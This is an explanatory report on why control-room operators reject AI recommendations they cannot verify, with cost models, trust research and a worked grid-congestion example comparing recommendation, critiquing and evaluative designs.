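# Human oversight of AI decision support in operations centres: why operators reject recommendations they cannot verify

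## Operations centres, decision support and the operator who decides

An operations centre is a room or organisation from which specialists monitor and direct a live system, such as a power grid, an airspace, a railway, a chemical plant or a company's computer network. The operator, who may be called a controller, dispatcher or analyst, is the specialist on duty who makes the decisions and answers for them. Decision support is software that informs or advises the operator but leaves the decision to them. Much of this software only points out problems, but some also recommends what to do about them. Operators sometimes reject these recommendations, and one explanation is that they have no practical way to check them.

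Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, give a deliberately simple example from the French transmission operator RTE, where they work. At 7:00 an operator starts monitoring a grid with two areas. Forecasts warn of an incident in the first area at about 9:00, with three available remedies. They also warn of an incident in the second area at about 8:30, with only one available preventive action. The operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take that action.

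Suppose software recommends a switching action, which reconnects lines inside a substation so that power takes another route. Suppose too that nobody can operate these switches remotely, so a crew must leave now to prevent an overload expected in ninety minutes. An overloaded line carries more current than it can bear without overheating. If the overload persists, the line may disconnect, and its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Switching is a cheap way to prevent this, but *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that the possible combinations are very numerous, even on the small test grids that researchers use. No operator can work through them in two minutes, which is a good reason to want the software.

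Marot and colleagues list several worries the operator still has: the forecast may not be reliable yet, the action may leave the other area less secure, and a new maintenance outage may be missing from the simulation.

### What operations centres have in common

Operators act on a running system that nobody can pause while they think. This is true of air traffic controllers, ambulance dispatchers, and security analysts deciding whether to cut a server off from the network. The time they have to decide varies, even within one control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software for planning the next day's switching at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. For that task, operators can wait an hour for an answer.

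Operators are also trained and accountable. Grid operators are engineers who know their own area deeply, and Marot and colleagues report that learning a different system can take months. Operators remain responsible for their decisions however good the software becomes, so one who accepts a bad recommendation has made a bad decision and may have to explain it.

Serious emergencies are rare, so operators get little practice at the decisions that matter most, and developers have few real cases for testing their software.

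Finally, the software lacks information that the operator has or can get. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list fourteen constraints on a switching action. Optimisation software can take four of them into account directly, including current and voltage limits and scheduled equipment outages. The other ten include short-circuit limits, system stability, the order in which to throw the switches, and whether staff are available to do the work, which was the problem with the crew in the example above. Developers have narrowed this gap a little. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, include the number of switching actions among their objectives, alongside the worst-case load on the lines, but minimising that number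 does not account for a crew being at another site.

### Alerts, diagnoses, recommendations and automatic action

Software can take on more or less of the operator's job. An alert warns that a line will probably overload at 8:30. A diagnosis adds the cause, perhaps strong wind combined with a line out for maintenance. A recommendation names a specific action or verdict, such as reconnecting particular lines at a substation. With automatic action, the software operates the switches itself.

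A single product may do several of these things. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned grid assistant that sends alerts with confidence levels and also recommends actions. Even then, the operator can check an alert by comparing it with measurements and forecasts, whereas checking a recommendation means working out what the grid would look like after the action and whether something else would have been better. Viebahn and colleagues warn that operators who are used to software that finds problems will not necessarily trust software that offers solutions.

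The best-known scale for these differences comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguished ten levels of automation, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later restated. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards, down to nothing.

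Decision support covers levels 2 to 5. Level 5 still requires the operator's approval, but at level 6 the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is busy with another alarm lets it through by not responding.

Parasuraman and colleagues added that a single number is too crude to describe how automated a whole system is, because software can automate four functions to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A switching tool may automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the execution. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found switching-optimisation tools partly in operation at 13 transmission operators, mostly with a support team that runs the simulations and advises the control-room operators.

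These levels are useful for describing a system, but it is doubtful that they predict how well people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that models from human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) have been of little use in predicting performance. A designer cannot predict how often operators will follow a tool's recommendations just from knowing that it is at level 4.

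### Trust, reliance and verification

Researchers distinguish trust in automation from reliance on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. An operator may also follow advice they distrust because they have no time to work out an alternative.

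Safety depends on whether operators' trust matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Too much trust leads people to rely on automation when they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to give up the benefits of automation, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Trust should also be specific. An operator may be right to trust a tool's load forecasts and distrust its switching advice, and a questionnaire about trust in "the system" will not measure this difference.

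In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for how people use automation. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people left with the remaining work. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, a detector that catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal checks will produce about a hundred false alarms for each real one. An operator who stops responding is right that almost every alarm is false, but will miss the real fault.

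Automation bias is the form of misuse that matters most in decision support. It occurs when operators follow wrong automated advice or miss a problem because the system did not report it.

The obvious protection is verification, which means confirming that a recommendation is sound before acting on it, without redoing the whole task. In the grid example, the operator could enter the proposed switching into the control room's simulator and look at the resulting loads, which is far quicker than searching for a solution from scratch. Checking still takes time and attention and carries some risk, which may be too much with two minutes left. The simulator also would not show anything about the crew.

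### Four outcomes, and why acceptance rates mislead

Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts right recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Rejecting a right recommendation is called disuse, and accepting a wrong one is called automation bias. The table gives invented figures for three operators who each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate |
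|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Operator B | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Operator C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

Operator A catches every error. Operator B rejects one recommendation in ten regardless of quality, and so catches one error by chance. Operator C rejects only good advice. All three have the same acceptance rate, but the oversight of Operators B and C makes decisions worse. They make the right call 82 and 80 times out of 100, while someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 90 times.

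The reason is simple algebra. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then

acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Oversight depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, which cannot be calculated from the overall acceptance rate alone. That rate becomes even less informative as the software improves. If 99% of the advice is right, a perfect overseer accepts 99% of it and an operator who approves everything accepts 100%, a difference of only one percentage point.

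Control rooms can easily measure how often operators agree with an AI's recommendations. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), which concerns a detector at the particle physics laboratory CERN, includes a plan to log every operator command and compare it with the AI's recommendations. The proposal also provides for measuring the accuracy of the answers, which is essential because the comparison measures only agreement. Operators may agree with advice because they checked it, because they accepted it without checking, or because they had already decided on the same action. A log of recommendations also omits cases in which the software should have reported a problem but did not.

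Filling in the table for a real control room is hard because somebody has to decide which advice was right. When an operator rejects a switching action, nobody sees what it would have done. If the operator accepts it and no overload follows, the action may have worked, or the forecast may have been wrong. Marot and colleagues include outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by how the person made it, among the errors operators are prone to. Researchers who score operators' decisions can make the same error.

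Operators can have good reason to reject the plan that scores best on the software's objective. In a test on a model of the German grid, Gardner and colleagues used an optimiser to plan twelve hours of switching. The plan improved the optimiser's objective by 47.3% but required 76 switching actions, and the researchers did not expect grid operators to accept it. When they held the grid in one layout for the last seven hours, the objective worsened by at most 0.5%. The first plan still scored better, and a log would have recorded its rejection as disuse. But operators would have had to carry out and validate all 76 actions, and the small loss from holding one layout suggests that it would have been reasonable to prefer the second plan.

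The errors in the table also differ in severity. An operator who accepts bad advice on a strained grid may black out a region. Rejecting good advice on a quiet afternoon may waste some money, though the operator may have had an equally good idea of their own.

### Bainbridge's ironies

If the software is right nearly all the time, the operator's main contribution is to catch the rare error, and Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that the job itself makes people bad at this. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where a person watches over an automatically controlled process. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that the operator no longer uses, so manual control becomes poorly timed and knowledge becomes slow to recall. An operator who steps in also lacks a current picture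 of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Monitoring is no easier, and Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". Even highly motivated people can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, but if managers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should have the last word.

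This conclusion is too strong for decision support. An operator who receives advice still makes decisions, and some advice is much easier to check than to produce, as the simulated switching action shows. But Bainbridge also notes that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, computer help made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. Where people must check the details, Bainbridge recommends that the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot tell where the disagreement begins.

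*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from other people's studies and a few observations, without measurements of its own. Even so, a review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Marot and colleagues fear the same problem in grid control rooms, where persuasive recommendations could gradually erode the expertise that operators need when the software fails.

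Bainbridge also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Bainbridge takes this as a sign of how much the operators valued their skill, since people who keep their skill know that they can take over. That motive has little to do with whether the operators could verify what the automation was doing. The evidence therefore needs to show whether operators reject advice because they cannot check it or for other reasons, such as past false alarms, knowledge that the software lacks, or the wish to keep their skills. It also needs to show whether the advice they reject is the advice that was wrong.

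## When it is reasonable to reject advice that cannot be checked

An operator who rejects advice that is usually right may be making a sensible choice. That depends on how often the advice is right, how much better it is than the operator's own solution, how much damage it does when it is wrong, and how much time and effort it takes to check. A small model shows how these quantities combine.

### The cost of checking

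Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is right. A right recommendation gains *G* compared with the operator's own solution, and a wrong one loses *L*. Checking costs *c*, which includes the operator's time and attention and any danger from the delay. The operator has three choices:

- Using their own solution is worth 0, because it is the baseline.
- Accepting the advice unchecked is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
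- Checking first is worth *pG* − *c* if the check is perfect, because the operator accepts right advice and otherwise falls back on their own solution.

Suppose the software's advice is right 19 times out of 20 (*p* = 0.95), with a gain of *G* = 1 when it is right and a loss of *L* = 50 when it is wrong, as when a switching action would save a little money but could cause an outage. Accepting the advice unchecked has an expected value of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, while ignoring it is worth 0. If a check costs 0.3, checking is worth 0.65 and is the best choice. If a check costs 1.2, checking is worth −0.25, so the operator does best to ignore the advice.

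Accepting a recommendation unchecked is better than using the operator's own solution only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 50/51, or about 98%. Checking is better than using the operator's own solution only if *c* is less than *pG*, which here is 0.95. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, analyse the same three choices for consumers and show that checking is better than accepting unchecked when *c* is less than the expected loss from bad advice, which here is 2.5. Their recommender is a platform that profits from some bad recommendations. Control-room software normally has no such motive, so their arithmetic applies here without their conclusions about the platform's behaviour.

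The next table keeps *G* = 1 and *L* = 50 and makes the software more accurate.

| Advice is right | Accept unchecked | Check at 0.3 | Check at 1.2 | Best choice if a check costs 0.3 | Best choice if a check costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −1.55 | 0.65 | −0.25 | Check | Own solution |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.69 | −0.21 | Check | Accept unchecked |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.20 | Accept unchecked | Accept unchecked |

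When checking takes a lot of effort, it is never worthwhile, and the operator should switch directly from rejecting all advice to accepting all of it as the software improves. When checking takes little effort, it is worthwhile until the advice is right about 99.4% of the time.

The operator who stops checking at 99.9% saves effort but makes slightly worse decisions. Not counting the effort of checking, a checked decision is worth 0.999 and an unchecked one 0.949. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses this kind of measure, which counts the quality of the decision and ignores what the person spent on information. On this measure, advice can make decisions worse by changing how much further information people gather. The difference between decision quality and effort matters in an operations centre because the operator spends their own time on the check, while the public bears most of the harm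 from a blackout.

Another assumption of the model is that the operator has a decent solution of their own. An operator with no workable plan gains far more from good advice. With *G* = 20 and the other figures unchanged, accepting 95%-reliable advice unchecked is worth 16.5, so rejecting it because it is hard to check would be a serious mistake.

Operators do not consciously make this calculation. Lee and See note that expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative. But people may still respond to the effort involved. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an AI's explanation against the benefit, and that some explanations fail because they do not make checking much easier. The model is best used to judge whether a rejection was reasonable, regardless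 of how the operator reached it.

### Checks that miss errors

Real checks are imperfect, like the control-room simulator that leaves out the crew. Suppose the check catches only 80% of wrong recommendations and never raises a doubt about a right one. The operator then still accepts one wrong recommendation in five, so checking is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*) × 0.2 × *L* − *c* = 0.95 − 0.5 − *c*

At *c* = 0.3 this is 0.15, down from 0.65. The highest *c* at which an operator should make a check falls from 0.95 to 0.45, so checks with *c* between those values are no longer worth making.

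Imperfect checks also lead people to reject good advice. If the 80% check lowers the payoff by 0.3 and makes the operator reject more than about 16% of correct recommendations, the operator would do better to use their own solution from the start.

People without a dependable test can do much worse than this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Changing the interface altered how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. With those rejection rates and the cost model's figures, even a check that took no time or effort would be worth about −0.84, which is better than accepting everything but worse than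 ignoring the software. An operator with a good simulator should do better than these participants, but one who only glances at a recommendation and feels that it is wrong may not.

A person who starts with an answer of their own faces a related problem. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the combined accuracy of a person and an AI. The pair is right if both are right, if only the person is right and rejects the advice, or if only the AI is right and the person follows it. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors, and the person follows 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Together they are right 72% + 4% + 12.6% = 88.6% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone, even though the person has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

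### Why most alarms can be false

As in the earlier example of a rare fault, *p* can be very low for alarms even when the detector is good. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real event, and a detector catches 95% of real events but also goes off in 2% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, 100 of them real events, it gives 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are true.

A detector that caught every real event would raise this share only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. Designers often accept a higher false-positive rate instead. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

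These alarms may still be worth investigating, because an alarm makes a real event 45 times as likely. Suppose catching a real event has a benefit of 100 and investigating an alarm has a downside of 1. With a 4.5% chance that the alarm is real, each investigation has an average net benefit of 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Ignoring alarms becomes reasonable when the downside exceeds 4.5, which can happen on a busy shift, when time spent on one alarm leaves less for another.

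Silence from the same detector is much more informative. Only 5 of the 97,907 cases without an alarm contain a real event, about one in 20,000. An operator can therefore have good reason to doubt the detector's alarms and still trust its silence. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that these are two separate dimensions of trust. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alarm, and reliance, in this narrower sense, means not acting when it gives none. False alarms give operators a reason to comply less, and missed events give them a reason to rely less. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) develops the distinction and groups the influences on both responses into normative factors, task features and operator features.

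People only partly adjust to these differences. In Meyer's experiment, students working on a simulated production task kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to sort faulty products from sound ones by the length of bars on a screen. They set the difficulty so that a student working alone would be right about 80% of the time, then gave half the students an aid that was 90% accurate and the other half one that was 70% accurate. Students with the better aid used it too little, though feedback after each decision on whether they had been right improved this. Students with the worse aid used it when they should have ignored it, even with feedback.

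These students had an easier statistical problem than most operators, because half of the products were faulty. If only one product in 1,000 were faulty, and the better aid was just as good at telling faulty products from sound ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true. False alarms also affect behaviour less consistently than this arithmetic suggests. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings at both high and low reliability, and cites earlier simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same as false-alarm rates varied.

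### Who gets the blame

The calculation so far counts only the effect on the grid, but operators also answer for the result, which can lead them to accept advice they should reject or reject advice they should accept. Suppose there is no time to check, and accepting advice that is right 95% of the time is worth −1.55 to the grid. If managers penalise an operator by 2 for each right recommendation they reject, rejecting carries an average penalty of 1.9, so the operator is better off accepting even though the advice is bad for the grid. Now suppose the advice is right 99% of the time, so that accepting is worth 0.49 to the grid, but an operator who follows a machine into an error receives extra blame equivalent to a penalty of 60. Accepting is then worth −0.11 to the operator, who rejects advice that would have helped the grid.

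The best evidence on whether people are blamed more for following advice or for rejecting it comes from medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 US adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor who received an AI recommendation for either a standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, then accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it, but 4.55 when the AI had recommended the larger one. The second score was lower than the 5.09 for doctors who followed the AI and gave the larger dose.

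Specialists may judge differently. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US and German adults and with 248 German physicians, the profession that supplies German courts with their experts. The physicians rated the standard dose at 6.03 when it followed the AI's advice and 5.79 when it went against it, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave a lower rating, 5.31, to a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, but that doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice. By analogy, a control-room operator who rejects advice that matches the written procedure is exposed to blame, but colleagues may place little blame on one who follows the procedure instead of an unorthodox recommendation.

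People who follow an AI's advice are also held slightly more responsible than those who follow a human's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker who had followed advice to behave generously and the adviser who gave it. On a scale where 50 meant equal shares, human advisers received 37.5 and AI advisers 35. The difference is tiny, and participants did not punish decision-makers differently depending on whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

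None of these experiments involved a control room, a supervisor or an accident inquiry, so it remains uncertain whether blame makes operators more likely to accept advice or to reject it. Either way, operators can be accountable for more than they cause. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure the human's share in causing an outcome. An operator who always follows advice they cannot check contributes almost nothing by this measure but remains fully accountable for the outcome.

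### How well people judge reliability

In the model, *p* is a property of the software, but operators act on their own estimate of it. Trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, when that estimate is about right. They also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the automation's ability. An operator with poor resolution might regard tools that are right 95% and 99% of the time as equally "pretty reliable", even though, when checking takes a lot of time or effort, the operator should reject advice from the first and accept it from the second. Trust should also change from moment to moment if the software's ability does, for example when a storm makes the forecasts worse.

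Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base trust on: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). They report that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. An operator who cannot follow the software's method has to judge it mostly by its performance, so a single bad recommendation may badly damage their trust.

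*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports this kind of reaction in five studies. In the first, participants predicted how well business students would do on their course. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts and how each turned out. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing human errors, which were larger, did not put people off human forecasts in the same way.

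This rejection was unreasonable by the standard of the cost model. A bad forecast lost participants at most a small bonus, so *L* was small, and in the first study the algorithm's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Operators who are allowed to change a recommendation already meet that condition.

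Other experiments found the opposite tendency, known as algorithm appreciation. Researchers reused one of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks, predicting how US states rank by airline passengers, but showed participants no past results. In this version, 66% chose the algorithm over their own estimate, and 88% chose it over another participant's estimate. The findings are compatible, since people can start out willing to use an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail. Operators see their software fail sooner or later, so their situation is closer to the experiments in which participants saw the algorithm fail.

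Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers, with no professional skill in the task and no responsibility for the outcome. The limited evidence on specialists is mixed. In the research on algorithm appreciation, 70 US national security professionals gave less weight to advice than lay participants did, whether it came from people or from an algorithm. Their forecasts with algorithmic advice were also less accurate than the lay participants', though the comparison covered only three questions. But Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Experience with a particular kind of automation may matter as much as expertise in the subject. Lee and See also warn against assuming that laboratory findings hold in real workplaces, where trust develops over long periods and through colleagues and procedures.

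### When a track record can replace checking

The main objection to this emphasis on checking is that people often have good reason to follow advice they cannot verify. If a tool has been right in thousands of cases, its record is evidence about the next one. The cost model supports this. With *L* = 50, an operator should accept advice that is right 99% of the time if a check costs 1.2. Aviation rules even require pilots to follow collision-avoidance instructions, because there is no time to work out whether they are right.

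Relying on a tool's record can also cost less than checking each recommendation. If thorough testing costs 300 and the tool then gives 10,000 recommendations, the testing costs 0.03 per recommendation, against 1.2 for an operator's check. The engineers who test the tool also have days to do it, while an operator has minutes to check a recommendation.

A track record can justify accepting advice that cannot be checked only if conditions are stable, someone knows the error rate, and the tests cover cases like the one at hand. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of giving 20 right recommendations in a row, so a good first month is weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 2% or so that the cost model requires, an operator would need to see about 150 recommendations without an error. If a mistake costs 1,000 instead of 50, the number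 rises to about 3,000. A control room can collect that many cases for routine forecasts, but not for emergencies that occur a few times a year. Simulated cases help only as far as the simulator is realistic.

A high average accuracy can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter. Suppose 95% of recommendations concern routine conditions, where the tool is right 99.9% of the time, and 5% concern a strained grid, where it is right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, which would justify accepting every recommendation unchecked if the operator knew nothing more. But on the strained grid, unchecked acceptance has an expected value of 0.8 − 10 = −9.2. An operator who can tell the two conditions apart should therefore follow the tool in routine conditions and reject unchecked advice when the grid is strained, although in a log this would look like abandoning a proven tool under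 pressure.

A tool's track record can also become a poor guide when conditions change, such as after a new power line, a shift in the mix of wind and solar generation, or a software update. An attacker who learns what a security tool overlooks can deliberately make its past success irrelevant. Control rooms can limit the problem by checking a random sample of recommendations afterwards, when there is time, and by recording results separately for different operating conditions.

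Even a sound and current track record does not override what the operator knows about the current case. If the crew needed for a switching action is two hours away, the software's past success has no bearing on whether the action can happen in time.

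## Systems that propose a decision and systems that help operators check one

Operators can apply what they know about the current case, such as where the crew is, only if they can see which part of a recommendation that knowledge affects. How easily they can see this depends on the design of the decision support, even when the underlying calculations are the same.

Take an invented case of congestion, which means that a line would have to carry more power than its limit allows. At 11:00 an operator is looking at the forecast for 15:00. Grid operators plan so that the failure of any single line overloads no other, a rule that engineers call N-1. The forecast breaks this rule: if line B failed, line A would carry 112% of its limit. Line C, which normally has the same limit as line A, would carry 74%. The software has found three remedies:

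- Splitting a substation, so that some lines that met there no longer connect, pushes power from line A to line C.
- Taking line D out of service does the same to a smaller extent.
- Redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more, relieves line A with little effect on line C.

| If line B fails at 15:00 | Line A | Line C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 112% | 74% | none |
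| Split the substation | 90% | 96% | almost none |
| Take line D out | 98% | 88% | almost none |
| Redispatch | 99% | 76% | €30,000 |

The software recommends the split because its highest loading, 96%, is lower than the 98% and 99% of the other remedies. But this morning inspectors found a damaged joint on line C, and engineers cut the line's limit by 10%. They recorded the change in the maintenance log, but nobody has entered it in the software. Against the new limit, the split would load line C to 107%. Taking line D out would keep both lines at 98%, which makes it the best remedy by the software's rule.

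### Four things to verify

An operator who needs to know whether the input data are real and current can check the source records: the measurement, the time it was taken, the forecast version and the log entry. Here the operator would find that the software's limit for line C is older than the log entry about the joint. Checking source records does not verify the calculation, and a genuine, recent record can still be wrong if a sensor is faulty.

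The operator may also need to know whether the conclusion follows from the data, so the software can display the constraints it applied next to the results. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, did this in a system that helps airline pilots choose another airport when they cannot reach their destination. Each column of a table shows one criterion, such as the fuel left on arrival, and a yellow or red highlight marks an airport that barely meets it or fails it. Pilots can edit the criteria. But the system ranks airports by a weighted sum of many scores, and the researchers concede that it is hard to work out exactly why one airport comes first. The grid software's rule is much simpler, and anyone can see that 96 is less than 98, but its recommendation is still wrong even though it follows correctly from the data.

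Operators can use what-if simulation to check whether an action will have the predicted effect. Grid operators already do this routinely with programs that calculate how power will divide among the lines, as *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) notes. Such a program can be a real test of an optimiser's plan, because many optimisers use a simplified calculation. The one in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026), for example, ignores variations in voltage. But a simulation that uses the same outdated limit for line C will still show the split as acceptable. It may also cover only some of the physics. The optimiser in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) runs a full power-flow calculation on its best plans, but leaves short-circuit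 currents and dynamic stability for operators to study if necessary.

The hardest thing to verify is that nothing important was left out. Alternatives help, because comparing plans can reveal things that a single plan hides. Redispatch leaves line C at 76% and the split takes it to 96%, which is a reason to look at line C. However, all three remedies come from the same software, so they miss the same things. People have to supply what is missing. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, collected such knowledge by showing operators switching plans and asking "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" Even the rejection of a good plan is useful, because developers can build the operator's answer into the next version, but operators will still have to account for recent faults, such as a joint that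 failed that morning.

### A single recommendation

In the simplest design, the operator sees one message, "Split the substation: line A falls from 112% to 90%", and two buttons. The operator can check only that 90 is less than 100 from this screen. To learn what happens to line C, they have to enter the split in a separate simulator, and then look up the limit to find the error. Nothing on the screen prompts them to take either step.

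Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls this backward reasoning. The operator starts from a finished answer and works back to the facts, and so has to review the answer as well as solve the original problem. For a complex decision, the review can take as much effort as the answer saves.

Developers can improve the design without abandoning recommendations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an assistant that recommends several switching actions and shows the likely result of each, and the operator confirms one. An operator using such an assistant would see line C's 96% on the screen.

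### A critic of the operator's own plan

With a critiquing system, the operator first enters a plan, and the software then comments on it. ATTENDING, an early example from the 1980s, commented on anaesthetists' plans for their patients.

Suppose the operator has heard about the damaged joint and plans to take line D out. The critic reports that the plan keeps to all limits, with a highest loading of 98%, but that splitting the substation would lower this to 96%. The operator ignores this objection because they can see that it depends on line C's old limit. They can tell where their disagreement with the computer begins, which Bainbridge worried operators could not do.

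An operator who has not heard about the joint might plan the split, and the critic would not flag it because the plan breaks none of the rules in the software. The operator could easily mistake the lack of a warning for approval. A critic is also little use to an operator who has no plan, which is when a recommendation is most useful.

The prototype by Gardner and colleagues comes close to a critic, although the software makes the first proposal. Operators can confirm, edit, add or forbid a switching action, then rerun the optimiser for only the hours they want to change. Our operator could forbid the split and get line D as the answer. The screen shows the substation and its power flows before and after the action. Gardner and colleagues think operators should see these flows both for the intact grid and after the worst single failure, but the prototype cannot yet show the flows after a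 failure. This gap is serious because line A might carry a comfortable 70% on the intact grid, and the operator would see no sign of the problem the plan is meant to solve.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for TenneT's grid software, in which operators would enter their own actions and compare them with the recommended ones. The software could also prompt operators to check whether a recommended action is consistent with what they know. In the example, that prompt might remind the operator of the joint.

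### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against as many options as you want to discuss, but never picks one. Miller argues that decision support should be more like Prudence, an approach called evaluative AI, or evaluative support in this report. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence, because choosing between imaginary friends at a talk is very different from using software on a busy shift.

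Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor can open each one. For one type of skin cancer, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

In the grid example, the operator would see the table of remedies with the arguments on each side:

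- The split has the lowest highest loading, but adds 22 percentage points to line C and leaves it only 4 points of room.
- Taking line D out adds less to line C, but leaves line A at 98% and the grid with one line fewer.
- Redispatch barely affects line C, but costs €30,000 and leaves line A at 99%.

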